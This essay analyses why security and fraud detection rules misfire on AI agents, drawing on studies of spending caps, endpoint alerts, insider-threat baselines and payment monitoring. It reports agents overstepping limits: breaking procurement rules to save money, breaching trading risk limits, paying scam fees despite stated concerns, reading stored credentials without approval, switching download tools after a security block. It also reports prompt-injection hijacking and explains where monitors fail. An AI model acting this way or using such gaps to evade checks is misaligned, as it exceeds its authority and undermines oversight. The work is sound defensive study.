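Human buyers also keep purchases just below approval limits, but not mainly by splitting them. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) examines public purchasing in Colombia, where contracts above a threshold must go through a different tender procedure. For each small purchase, the study counts other purchases the same public body made in the same product family within 45 days. Purchases in the last 5 per cent below the threshold were no more likely to have a related purchase of this kind than those far below it. They were only 0.6 percentage points more likely to have one from the same supplier, on a base of 2 per cent. Some contracts grew after the award instead. Of those just below the threshold, 48.9 per cent later received an addition, compared with 44.1 per cent of those just above it.

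The chair orders would stand out in data like these. All three were less than 5 per cent below the cap, and they went to the same supplier within minutes of each other. By this measure, an innocent agent looks more like someone splitting a purchase than most of the Colombian officials who stayed just under the threshold do.

AP2 has a rule that bears on the case. An agent may not use the same advance approval for several different purchases, unless, under AP2's list of constraints, the user has set conditions for reusing it. With a single approval capped at 500 dollars, the agent could buy four chairs and would then have to come back to the user. This would put the other eight chairs in front of a person in both versions of the story, at the price of a pointless interruption where the cap is only a batch size. (It would not necessarily put them in front of the director.)

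### Is a limit a permission or a boundary?

Whether an agent stops to ask depends partly on how it interprets its spending limit. "Up to 500 dollars" can mean that the agent may spend that much on whatever the task turns out to require. It can also mean that the user approved only the kinds of purchases they had in mind, so anything unexpected needs a new decision even if it fits within the limit.

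*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) found agents reasoning in both ways. It tested web agents on 363 rebuilt scam websites, most of them based on sites that victims, watchdogs or authorities had reported. Each site showed a sign of the fraud before the last step, such as a payment. The researchers gave agents running on six models ordinary tasks, such as booking a rental or buying a course. Depending on the model, the agents took the harmful last step in 11 to 35 per cent of attempts.

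Many of these agents had noticed that something was wrong. One questioned a 150-dollar deposit to a private owner that, according to the site, would not count towards the rental, but paid it anyway. Of the 354 deceived agents that expressed a concern, 317 gave the user's request as their reason for going ahead, and some of them treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees or private payees. By contrast, in 1,230 of the 1,700 cases where agents stopped and warned the user, they stated that the request did not authorise the website's terms. On 105 tasks, agents running on different models named the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

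The 317 figure covers every appeal to the user's request, so it does not show how often a spending limit affected the decision. Wu and colleagues also caution that these are the agents' stated explanations, which may not be the real causes, and they found no clear link between an explicit budget and going ahead after a concern. Their evidence does support the narrower conclusion that some models continue and others stop when given the same request. An agent that takes the cap as permission can place all three chair orders without trying to get around the director. One that takes it as a boundary has reason to ask first, because the total is almost three times the cap.

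Small changes in wording can greatly change how agents behave. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence to the request warning that some websites may be scams, three of the models fell for the scam in 2 per cent of payment tasks, down from 34 per cent. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found that agents are similarly sensitive to how a company states its rules. They asked agents on 12 models to choose a supplier of printer toner, where suppliers with an environmental certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the instructions stated that a regulation "requires" certified suppliers, ten of the models complied every time. When the instructions also mentioned a small fine and unlikely audits, Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied in 34 per cent of trials, down from 100 per cent.

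These agents were less innocent than the one buying chairs, since their instructions contained the rule and they broke it to save money. But they seldom hid it. In 96 per cent of more than 6,000 violations, they mentioned the regulation in their stated reasoning. People who evade a rule usually benefit from keeping quiet about it, so a detector built for people may depend on concealment that an agent has no reason to attempt.

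Agents can also exploit a limit knowingly. According to *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), this requires an agent to represent its own goal, infer the other party's goal, and recognise that the two conflict and that the instruction is ambiguous. In one example, an agent whose goal is to keep as many gold rings as possible is asked for "some" of them, and can comply by handing over one. The agent buying chairs has no such conflict, because its task doesn't depend on avoiding the director's approval. If it also had a deadline of noon today and the director were away until Monday, waiting for approval would prevent it from meeting its goal. Three orders of 480 dollars would then be harder to call innocent, although the list of payments would be identical.

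### What an alert is worth when agents are common

How much this harms a detector depends on how many honest customers use agents and how often those agents show the pattern. The figures in the following example are invented unless a source is named.

A bank has 100,000 accounts, and the owners of 100 of them split payments to avoid a check. A rule flags 60 of those 100 accounts and 0.5 per cent of the 99,900 honest ones, or about 500. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are guilty, is 60 out of 560, or about 10.7 per cent.

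Now let agents run 10,000 of the honest accounts, and let 20 per cent of these show the pattern because of caps, batches and retries. They generate 2,000 false alarms. People still run the other 89,900 honest accounts, which generate about 450. In general,

precision = G × r ÷ (G × r + P × p + A × a)

where G is the number of guilty accounts and r is the share of them that the rule flags, P and A are the numbers of honest accounts run by people and by agents, and p and a are the shares of those that it flags. Here that is 60 ÷ (60 + 450 + 2,000), or about 2.4 per cent. A reviewer who used to find one guilty account in about nine alerts now finds one in about 42.

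An honest account run by an agent is 40 times as likely to trigger the rule as one run by a person, so agents cause half of all false alarms once they run only about 2.4 per cent of honest accounts.

The average also hides a large difference between people and agents. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 0.5 = 120 for people. If the agents of guilty owners also show the pattern 60 per cent of the time, the ratio for agents is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. The odds of guilt before an alert are about 1 to 1,000 in both groups, so an alert raises the probability of guilt to almost 11 per cent for a person but only 0.3 per cent for an agent.

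A likelihood ratio of 3 could be optimistic. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models on simulated financial work, including trades under a limit on how much of a risky asset the agent could hold. None of the models broke the limit when a user asked outright for a trade that would do so. When the user only set a target for returns, two models broke it in 92 and 94 per cent of their trades, and two others in over 30 per cent. A breach by one of these four models would therefore be evidence that nobody had asked for it, giving a likelihood ratio below 1. The study doesn't give a figure for the bank's rule, because it tested exceeding a limit instead of staying under one, and because a dishonest user could learn to set a demanding target without mentioning the limit. It does show that guilty instructions need not make a suspicious pattern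 more common.

The bank could make the rule stricter, for example by sending an alert only if the pattern recurs in three separate weeks. This improves precision only if it removes a larger share of the false alarms than of the correct ones. Suppose the stricter rule halves the number of guilty accounts caught, from 60 to 30, and cuts the false alarms from people by nine-tenths, to 45. Agents may follow the same instructions every week, so their false alarms might fall only to 1,500. The bank would then have 30 guilty accounts among 1,575 alerts, or 1.9 per cent, which is lower precision than before.

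A requirement works better if agents seldom meet it. For example, it is hard for software to carry cash from branch to branch. If 10 per cent of guilty owners and one in a thousand of the others meet the requirement, as assumed earlier, the bank gets about 100 alerts, of which 10 are correct. Precision nearly returns to its original level, but the rule misses 90 of the 100 guilty owners.

Scoring agents separately is more promising, provided the bank can recognise them. If 10 of the 100 guilty owners use agents, the original rule gives these results:

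| Accounts run by | Guilty accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision | Alerts per guilty account found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | about 450 | 10.7% | 9 |
| Agents | 6 | 2,000 | 0.3% | 334 |
| Both together | 60 | about 2,450 | 2.4% | 42 |

The bank could keep the rule for people and drop it for agents. That would remove four-fifths of the alerts and miss only six guilty accounts that the rule used to catch. The bank would miss more once dishonest customers heard about the exemption, because an agent is not hard to get. If half of the guilty owners moved to agents, the bank would miss 30 of the 60 accounts it could have caught.

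Recognising agents is also a problem because, according to FICO, many banks have no system that can tell a person from an agent. If the bank mistook a quarter of the agents for people, about 500 false alarms about agents would return to the queue for human customers, and precision in that queue would fall by about half, to between 5 and 6 per cent. Asking customers to declare their agents would help with honest customers, but a dishonest one could declare an agent and keep making the payments himself.

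A bank can weigh each signal against what it knows about the customer instead of dividing customers into two groups. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *JevRisk*, tried this with a language model. Their software computed standard laundering red flags for each customer, and the model then judged the flags together with the customer's occupation and age and a summary of the transactions. On synthetic data from Scotiabank, the system ranked a random high-risk customer above a random low-risk one about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for counting red flags. "High risk" is the bank's own rating, not a finding of guilt. The customers in the data are also people, so the result supports using context in general more than using it on agents.

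For an agent, the most useful context would often be its spending cap, since a $480 payment is unremarkable under a $500 cap. But a score that accounted for the cap would clear the three chair orders in both versions of the story, including the one in which nobody had approved spending $1,440.

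## What happens when security software watches agents at work?

The bank example was imaginary, but security companies have recorded real agents setting off detection rules. Programmers run coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor on their work computers, where endpoint detection software already looks for intruders. Besides writing and testing code, these agents install programs, open network connections and use stored passwords, with the programmer's permissions.

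### A week of alerts at Sophos

Sophos examined seven days of data that its software collected from customers' Windows computers in June 2026. It picked out the detection rules that fired on activity started by an AI agent and grouped them using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It counted machines instead of alerts, so a rule that fired a hundred times on one computer counted once.

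Of the hits on rules that block an action, 56.2 per cent involved access to stored passwords and keys, and 28.8 per cent involved running code in ways that attackers favour. For rules that only record an action, the largest categories were evading detection (38.5 per cent) and command and control (34.0 per cent), which covers how an intruder communicates with a computer they have broken into. Sophos says agents trigger these rules because they make network calls, start other programs and write commands in ways that overlap with attackers' habits.

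The most common password rule fires when a process decrypts the login data saved in a browser. In one case, Claude Code was operating a browser through GStack, a widely used set of add-on skills for coding agents, and GStack decrypted the data as part of that job. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but thinks the rule was right to fire.

In another case, which looks worse, Claude Code shut down the browser and ran a script that read its stored logins. It also listed the credentials saved in Windows, and Sophos thinks that step alone would be enough to get an analyst on a call. The user had started the agent in a mode that skips its requests for permission, so presumably nobody approved the steps individually.

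Some of the other hits are harder to interpret. Cursor ran a script that tried to put a file into the Windows startup folder. The file's name suggested it would launch an application called EZConvert, but Sophos did not have the script and could not confirm its purpose. A further 4.1 per cent of the blocking hits came from a protective mode that stopped agents from running little-known programs, none of which appeared malicious in the cases Sophos examined. One rule, written more than five years ago, detects a way of formatting text that attackers used to disguise commands. Agents now format ordinary commands in a similar way, and Sophos has narrowed the rule to reduce false alarms.

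These percentages are shares of the hits, not error rates, so they do not mean that 56.2 per cent of agents touched stored passwords. Sophos did not publish the number of machines on which agents worked without triggering anything, so readers cannot calculate a false-positive rate. It also did not publish the rate at which the same rules catch real intruders, which they would also need for a likelihood ratio. The data had no comparison group of programmers working without agents, who may trigger some of the same rules.

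Sophos also doesn't give the number of machines, but it was probably small, judging by the percentages. The four password rules had shares of 42.6, 36.2, 12.8 and 8.5 per cent, and the smallest whole numbers that fit are 20, 17, 6 and 4. The smallest that fit the three blocking categories above are 41, 21 and 3 machines out of 73. Larger numbers could round to the same percentages, but it would be an unusual coincidence for them to match such small ones so closely. Sophos calls the data a first pass and thinks the shift is not large yet. The cases are therefore good evidence that agents trigger these rules innocently, but they don't reliably show how often this happens.

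### Trying a second tool after a block

The clearest of Sophos' cases is the Python download mentioned earlier. The agent, Codex, first tried a Windows tool for managing certificates, which attackers often use to download files. Sophos' software blocked it. One second later, the agent tried again with a different place to save the file. About ten minutes later, it tried several more variations, and within three seconds it had switched to a second Windows tool, meant for background transfers. Another rule blocked that too.

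Security teams used to learn a lot from seeing a program change methods after being blocked. A simple malicious script fails when the software blocks one of its steps, but a person at the keyboard can read the error and find another way. Sophos calls this "exactly what separates an active adversary from a dumb script", and adds that harmless agents now change methods routinely.

As with split deposits, the inference of bad intent depended on the effort involved and the lack of another reason for it. An honest programmer whose download failed would probably have opened a browser instead of trying one obscure tool after another. But these tools are among the obvious ways to fetch a file for an agent that works through a command line.

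*Codex Red*, the security company Huntress' account of an incident in March and April 2026, describes a developer who was using the agent Codex to build two web applications on a Linux computer. On 19 March he complained to Codex that his fans were loud. Intruders had installed a program that was using his processor to mine cryptocurrency, but Codex only slowed the processor down, which quietened the fans and left the miner running. A few hours later he installed Huntress' software, which began to raise alerts about both the intruders and Codex.

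One alert flagged a request from Codex to a web address on the developer's own machine. Codex was checking that his application worked, but an intruder exploring the machine might have sent the same request. The next day, intruders used a script that tried five ways to download its next component, one after another, until one succeeded. They later stole login keys, cloud credentials and other sensitive files, and set up eight ways of getting back in.

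That script's author had written the five methods in advance, so nobody needed to be at the keyboard when it ran. A change of method therefore never proved that a live human intruder was present, though it pointed to an attack whether a person or a script made it. The security news site The Hacker News observed in its report on the Sophos data that the same signals now come from harmless agents, agents that attackers run, and agents that attackers have hijacked.

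Huntress could tell the developer's commands from the intruders' mainly because it had Codex's session logs and chat history. Its analysts matched the developer's requests with when commands ran, which they found necessary but slow. The method also depended on those records surviving. In April an intruder deleted more than 40 system log files from the same computer. Deleting the chat history too would have removed much of the evidence that the developer's commands were innocent.

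### What 73,000 alerts contained

In a much larger review, *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) examined about 16.9 million alerts from many companies, all handled by Intezer, whose software sorts alerts for security teams. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43 per cent, involved AI tools. The monthly number of these AI-related alerts grew almost eightfold (a rise of 685 per cent) between February and June 2026. Fishbein also mentions 18-fold growth in six months, without explaining the difference. Fishbein does not report how fast the companies' use of agents grew over the same months, so the whole increase could come from more agents rather than more alerts per agent.

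Intezer sorted the AI-related alerts into three groups:

| Group | What it covers | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a rule | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Genuine risk | A real exposure, but no break-in | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise or an attacker's operation | 0.02% | 15 |

No outside party checked this sorting, and Intezer benefits if companies conclude that most alerts don't deserve an analyst's time. Any attack its reviewers missed would be in the first row. Fishbein found that the 15 or so attacks they did identify were phishing emails sent by outsiders, not the work of customers' own agents. The emails used the names of well-known AI products, and one was a fake invitation to a Gemini advertising workspace.

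The precision of these alerts therefore depends on what they are used to find. It was zero for customers' agents taking part in an attack and about 6 per cent, or one useful alert in 17, for dangerous practices.

The noise also includes two kinds of mistake. When employees installed the genuine Claude desktop application, some security products wrongly reported a ransomware operation. The rule that fired on GStack described the act correctly, because GStack did decrypt browser logins. It was wrong only if it implied that a thief was responsible. Better technical descriptions of events could fix the first kind of mistake but not the second. Fishbein gives no separate figures for them.

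A few rules that fire often can account for much of these totals. One rule at one customer, where a developer's agent was setting up its working environment, produced 55 per cent of the highest-severity alerts. Between 77 and 99 per cent of the alerts from each of the noisiest rules were harmless.

Intezer's software had also rated the same alerts automatically when they came in. It rated 79.8 per cent of them benign, while 94.1 per cent were classed as noise in the later review, so at least 14 per cent were harmless alerts that the software had rated suspicious or malicious. It closed 81.7 per cent without showing them to anyone and sent 5.4 per cent to a human analyst. Since it closed more alerts than it rated benign, it must have closed at least roughly 1,400 that it had rated suspicious or malicious.

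Neither Sophos nor Intezer compares agents with people. CrowdStrike, another security company, comes closest. Its product announcement, *AIDR* (2026), reports that agents generate leads at 2.5 times the rate of humans on the computers it monitors. A lead is activity that CrowdStrike's threat hunters consider worth a look. CrowdStrike's summary of its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) also describes a difference in the number of leads, but in its other announcement of the report, the company writes that leads from agents "grew at 2.5x the rate" of those from humans. It is therefore unclear whether the figure compares the number of leads or their growth. Even if it compares the number, an agent may run many more commands in a day than a person does, so 2.5 times as many leads could mean fewer leads per command.

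### Programs that behave identically

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives a reason why better-written rules alone can fail. The paper is about finding AI agents that employees run without their company's approval, not malicious agents, but its argument applies to both problems.

They divide what a detector can observe about a program into behaviour and identity. Behaviour includes which other programs it starts and how often it connects to the network. Identity includes the name of the software and the name of the service it connects to. Two programs are behavioural twins if they behave in the same way but differ in identity. Write β(a) for the behaviour of program a, and let f be any detector that uses behaviour alone. Then

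if β(a) = β(b), then f(β(a)) = f(β(b))

A detector must either flag both an agent and its harmless twin or miss both. This is trivial, as Canale and Soulis say, but its importance depends on how often twins or near-twins occur in practice.

The test used 12 simple imitation agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, each run five times on one Windows laptop. A typical imitation agent contacted a model provider every five seconds and sent a harmless command to a command shell each time. It used an invalid key, so no model answered. Three of the harmless workloads were copies of agents. One ran the same Python script as the agent it copied but contacted a public index of Python software instead of Anthropic.

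Canale and Soulis tried two rules based on behaviour alone. The narrower one flagged any script-running program, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection open and had started a command shell. It caught 9 of the 12 agents but also flagged 4 of the 9 harmless workloads (all three twins and a routine software installation). The broader rule applied to any program and caught 10 agents, with the same four false alarms. On the laptop itself, it also flagged a code editor and Windows' own file manager.

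For the narrower rule, this gives a likelihood ratio of 75 ÷ 44, or about 1.7, so an alert is very weak evidence that the program is an agent. The ratio depends heavily on the choice of workloads. Without the three twins, the rule would have raised one false alarm in six, and the ratio would be 4.5. Canale and Soulis built the twins as a worst case, and they warn that their results describe the test and not a real office. However, the package installation also caused false alarms, although they did not build it to do so.

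Their own detector also looks at identity. It checks whether a program is connected to a known model provider and whether it runs commands, and it uses other traces such as configuration files. It flagged none of the harmless workloads and caught all 12 agents in most of the runs. They had already corrected its mistakes on some of the same workloads, which partly explains the perfect score. It missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, and it detected an intermittently connected agent in only 15 of 40 scans.

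Bad intent makes the problem harder. Suppose two employees each tell an agent to collect the company's customer records, one for a sales report and the other for a competitor. The two agents may do exactly the same things until the file leaves the company. The difference lies in the employees' purposes, which can't be checked against a list the way model providers can.

*Behind the Prompt* (Dastidar, 2026) found a similar limit in 370,000 posts by 47,000 agents on a social platform built for them. The posts did not reveal whether an agent had acted on its own or on its operator's instructions. Dastidar considers this limit permanent for agents that people configure in private, even if detection tools improve. Behavioural data from the platform could still distinguish higher-quality agents from lower-quality ones across the whole population.

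Richer behavioural data could also distinguish some cases that otherwise look the same. Canale and Soulis point out that a model streams its reply and the agent issues its next command when the stream ends, a timing pattern that ordinary scripts lack. This pattern might identify a program as an agent, but it would not distinguish the two employees, since both use agents.

### Which assumptions of insider-threat baselines fail?

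Agents weaken several assumptions behind employee baselines, even though these baselines consider more than single acts. The baselines rely on the idea, made explicit in *HBEE* (2026), that an authorised user who turns against the organisation shows a different pattern of access or communication from loyal colleagues.

One assumption behind these rules is that an account belongs to one actor. Suppose an accountant asks an agent to check a year of invoices and goes home. The agent uses her login to open 4,000 files in ten minutes, late in the evening, in folders she has never visited. Security software that compares this with her usual activity will correctly flag the volume, the hour and the folders as unusual for her account. But she opened none of the files and may not know which ones the agent read. Fishbein notes that activity on a computer without its user's knowledge used to be a strong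 sign that an attacker had taken over. Analysts now have to find out first whether an agent was responsible.

Another assumption is that habits are fairly stable. Employees' work usually changes slowly, but an agent can switch from invoices to customer complaints as soon as someone gives it a new instruction. Giving the agent its own account would keep its activity out of the accountant's record, but the agent's baseline would then contain whatever jobs it did last month.

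Comparison with colleagues also becomes unreliable. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, a preview of conference sessions by the security company Splunk, Sharad warns that judging agents by human standards could cause a flood of false alarms, while treating them as ordinary automation could hide real problems. A scheduled backup does the same thing every night, so any change in it is suspicious, but companies use agents because they can vary what they do.

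Finally, an agent may search another department's files only because the instruction was vague or the first folder was empty, but detection rules are built on the assumption that unusual behavior has a motive.

These baselines worked poorly for people even before agents arrived. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), they produce far more false alarms than analysts can review, because telling malicious activity from the merely unusual requires knowing the person's role, current task and data. Agents make this problem worse, and a fair comparison would have to measure by how much.

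Nobody appears to have published a test in which a baseline built from employees' records scores the logs of agents doing ordinary work for those employees. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) comes closest. It uses logs from AgentDojo, a public set of tasks in which agents handle email, calendars, files and the like while attackers plant instructions in what the agents read. Single tasks were too short for a baseline, so Shavit joined them, 20 to 30 at a time, into sessions of about 51 actions and assigned the sessions to 12 imaginary users, each with a typical mix of tasks and a typical pace.

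The detector looked at the latest 20 actions and measured which tools the agent used, how varied its inputs were and how the actions were spaced in time. It then scored how far these were from a baseline, taken from either the user's earlier sessions or the start of the current one. In some test sessions, an attacker's instructions hijacked the agent during one or two tasks. With these baselines and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the detector caught 7 to 12 per cent of the hijackings, compared with 5 per cent for flagging at random. Hijacked activity was therefore 1.4 to 2.4 times as likely as normal activity to be flagged.

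A check that compared each action with a plan based on the user's request caught 76 per cent, for a ratio of about 15. In a separate test, the full version of this check also interrupted 40 per cent of harmless tasks. The hijacked agents could be identified mainly by actions nobody had requested, and hardly at all by unusual behaviour.

Shavit's test differs from the missing test because its baselines came from agents rather than employees, and its threat was a brief intrusion, which is easy to miss among 51 actions. A baseline might work better against an agent that misbehaves for weeks. Each session also strung together unrelated tasks carried out by a 2024 model, and a real agent's work may be more regular.

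*Chimera* (Yu, 2025) tested existing insider-threat detectors on logs from simulated companies in which language models played the employees, including some disloyal ones. The detectors' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.83, compared with 0.99 on a standard data set. The drop suggests that the standard data set is too easy. Because the models were imitating people, the experiment does not show how the detectors would treat agents at work.

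Sharad is more optimistic about baselines, arguing that the methods security teams already use for insiders will also work for agents once the teams collect data on the agents' tool use and build baselines from it. The preview contains no results, and Shavit's figures are discouraging for at least one kind of attack. But a company that can recognise agents could at least build a separate baseline for them. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), a detector that could only answer "human" or "bot" labelled 39.1 per cent of agents' web-browsing sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third answer, the detectors they tested identified the agents perfectly. The detectors relied on traces of the software that controls the browser, which don't show what the agent is trying to do.

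### Are the alerts correct anyway?

Some of these alerts may be correct. If decrypting a browser's passwords is dangerous, a rule that stops it is working correctly, whoever or whatever was responsible. Sophos takes this view of several of its own cases, including the decrypted logins and the file in the startup folder, and wants some rules to keep firing on agents.

Fishbein's "genuine risk" group supports this. To get a single access token, one agent copied every secret in a Mac's password store into a temporary file, which another program could have read while it existed. In many other cases, users had turned off the agent's requests for permission, which left nobody to stop it if it encountered malicious instructions. CrowdStrike saw an agent try to complete a data-sharing task by putting sensitive company files in a public repository. If the attempt had succeeded, the files would have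 been public, even though an investigation into the employee's loyalty would have found nothing wrong.

However, an alert can identify an act correctly but mistake who did it, which affects how the company should respond. If an intruder has read the passwords, the company needs to disconnect the computer from the network, change the passwords and look for other machines the intruder has reached. If a developer's agent has read them for a harmless task, the company may only need to change its settings. Blocking the act is reasonable in both cases, but treating every such agent as an intruder would be very expensive at Intezer's volumes.

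The argument also covers only some of the rules. Reading a password store is dangerous in itself, but downloading Python from its official site is not. Switching tools after the first one fails, or formatting a command unusually, doesn't make the download more dangerous. Those signals were useful because of what they suggested about the person behind them, so they lose most of their value when the suggestion is wrong. Sophos' narrowing of its old formatting rule fits this distinction, although the company still lists repeated attempts with built-in download tools as suspicious.

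One rule in Fishbein's review detected a real risk, but not the one it was written for. The rule looks for ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades a user to paste a malicious command into their computer. Only 37 per cent of its AI-related alerts were harmless, a much lower share than for the other noisy rules. But it mostly caught coding agents whose users had switched off permission requests, so an analyst who looked for a malicious web page would not have found one.

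Elastic, another security company, describes a July 2026 case in which even a careful investigation could not identify the purpose of an agent's commands. On a developer's Mac, commands run under Claude Code opened a tunnel that made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet. They sent a username and password to the tunnel's public address, retrieved spending figures, and installed background jobs to keep the tunnel running after a restart. An intruder might do all of this to keep access to a machine, but so might a developer who wanted to check an advertising dashboard from home.

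Elastic advises keeping such alerts at high severity, even when the activity runs under a trusted coding agent, and recording both explanations when the evidence fits both. The tunnel exposed the laptop either way, so there was good reason to close it. But the decision to call the developer or treat the laptop as compromised depended on who had wanted the tunnel, and Elastic's records of commands and connections did not establish that.

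## What happens when payment monitoring meets agents that spend money?

A bank usually has less information about an agent's payment than a security company has about an agent's commands. Huntress could compare the commands on a computer with the developer's conversation with Codex, but a bank normally receives an amount, a payee, a time and some data about the device. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The bank therefore has to judge the payment mostly by its speed, hour, device and repetition, signals that designers of fraud systems chose for what they reveal about people.

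### Speed, hour, device and repetition

Honest customers trigger speed rules more often once they use agents, because an authorised agent can make hundreds of payments in seconds. Thieves may also trigger them less often. Thoma (2026), in *Agentic Commerce*, describes attackers' agents that adjust their pace and learn a platform's thresholds to stay under them. Both changes reduce the likelihood ratio. As an invented example, suppose a speed rule used to flag 60 per cent of thieves and 0.5 per cent of honest customers, a ratio of 120. If it now flags 30 per cent and 5 per cent, the ratio is 6. Thoma gives no figures, and he works for AtData, which sells identity data tied to email addresses as an alternative to such rules.

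The hour at which an agent makes a single payment means little, but the daily pattern over several weeks can still be informative. The best evidence comes from x402, a protocol in which a website answers an agent's request with a price and the agent pays before it receives anything. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth 44.1 million dollars, made on a public blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. It compared wallets that paid for publicly advertised services with wallets that provably paid themselves or passed money around a closed group.

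The customers of advertised services paid in a strong day-night rhythm, presumably because people gave their agents work during the day. The other wallets paid at almost the same rate around the clock. If one wallet is drawn at random from each group, the customer's wallet has the stronger rhythm about 85 per cent of the time. The telling sign was the lack of any quiet period, so a bank that treats night-time payments as suspicious would be looking for the wrong thing. This sign is not proof, because, as Ling and colleagues point out, an honest agent on a fixed schedule also pays with mechanical regularity.

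Device data can still tell a bank that an agent is shopping. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared human users with seven agents that operate a web browser, and found that typing, scrolling and mouse movement reliably separated the agents from the people and from each other. An opinion article, American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table*, argues that an agent has no meaningful network address, device fingerprint or typing rhythm, so its traffic can look just like a bot attack, but this is too strong for browser agents. However, these signals can't tell a bank whether the cardholder sent the agent, because a thief can use the same agent as an honest shopper and the mouse will move in the same way for both.

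Repeated small charges used to be a sign that a thief was testing stolen cards. An agent that buys data at a tenth of a cent per request also makes identical small payments, and may do so all day. Ling and colleagues list identical amounts and shared funding among the signals that stop working. A company that provides wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one account, as does someone who runs a thousand fake customers.

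Some newer systems keep the old signals and add information about the agent. In *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026), the transaction amount had the most influence on a trained fraud score, which also used night-time activity, the number of earlier transactions and the agent's delegated spending limit. The system detected more than 99 per cent of simulated attacks in four categories, such as impersonating an agent or exceeding its permissions, but only 72 per cent of attacks through compromised agents, which use valid credentials.

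### Are banks declining honest purchases?

Companies that sell fraud and dispute services warn that payment monitoring misfires on AI agents. In Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 warns merchants*, Monica Eaton, head of the dispute-management firm Chargebacks911, argues that merchants' systems cannot tell a legitimate agent from a malicious bot and will decline a growing share of honest sales. This is plausible, since the detection rules were built around human intent, but there seems to be no published decline rate for agents' purchases to check it against.

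Such a rate would be hard to measure. When a bank declines a person's card, the person sees a message and may try again or phone the bank. According to PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines*, an agent may instead give up, go to another shop or buy something different, without the customer ever learning of the decline. The customer then doesn't know to complain, and the bank may count the decline as a fraud prevented. A model trained on the bank's past cases could even repeat the mistake with more confidence.

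Some banks block agents deliberately. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon announced that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. A spokesperson told Hong, for *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (2026), that the bank supports data sharing that customers authorise through open-banking providers but does not let agents use customers' banking credentials. Royal Bank of Canada decided later that month to keep such agents out of its online banking too, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026).

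JPMorgan's restrictions also covered shopping. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report of 13 November that the bank was blocking purchases by agents that had been given customers' card numbers by the customers themselves. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, so whether a legitimate order went through could depend on which bank had issued the card.

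The presence of an agent is enough to trigger these blocks, so the bank doesn't have to guess anyone's motive. The blocks stop some honest purchases, though nobody has published how many. They work only on agents that the bank recognises, and there are ways round them. Stripe gets agents' purchases through with a one-time virtual card, although merchants complain that it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept.

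The banks have reasons for caution. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note about a criminal campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations, taking more than 600,000 card records from two of them. To get better evidence, a group of six banks wants each agent's purchase to include a record of what the customer asked for, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026).

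### A test with twenty kinds of fraud

Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, measured how well a detector designed for agents' payments works. Both are at the company Gordon AI, and the detector is their own. They distinguish five levels at which someone can observe a payment:

| Level | What a monitor can check |
|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's stated reasoning and the source of its instructions |
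| Payment request | The amount, payee, service and any key that marks a retry |
| Settlement | Whether the payment went through |
| Seller | Whether the price and payee are as expected |
| Principal | Whether the principal authorised this agent to take this action |

At each level, a monitor can look at a single request or at a history. A check on a single request can refuse the payment if information is missing, but a check that needs a history cannot refuse every payment without one, because all new customers lack a history. A seller can also shift the history by raising prices slowly. No single company observes all five levels, and no detector can catch a fraud at a level where it leaves no trace.

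The test traffic is synthetic. Srivastava and Paul took prices from 1,647 services in a real catalogue and based the simulated payments on 1,068 real ones. The real payments came from only six agents, one of which made 81.6 per cent of them, so the synthetic traffic may not resemble what a large bank would see.

Among the simulated honest agents, 14.6 per cent of purchases are priced more than 15 per cent above the quote, and 20.3 per cent of payments fail. Each agent has its own spending limit, between 2.5 and 12 times what it typically spends, so no fixed amount separates honest payments from dishonest ones.

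The detector had a review budget, which is the share of honest sessions it may flag, where a session is a sequence of actions by one agent. Srivastava and Paul wrote both the frauds and the detector, but they set the cut-offs using only honest sessions, so they could not tune the cut-offs to the frauds. With a budget of 10 per cent, the detector flagged 6.5 per cent of new honest sessions, and 7.6 and 7.2 per cent in two repetitions with fresh traffic. The budget applied to the detector's combined score because seven separate checks with a budget of 10 per cent each would together have flagged 47 per cent of sessions.

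The results varied greatly among the 20 kinds of fraud:

| Result | Kind of fraud and share of sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| Mostly detected | False identity (100%), profiting from retries (100%), reusing a payment key (96%), exceeding a limit (90%), raising amounts step by step (89%) |
| Partly detected | Planning to evade a rule (72%), stating one intention and doing another (59%), structuring (53%), adding charges bit by bit (43%), obeying planted instructions (38%), a tampered tool description (35%) |
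| Barely detected | Unusual speed (11%) |
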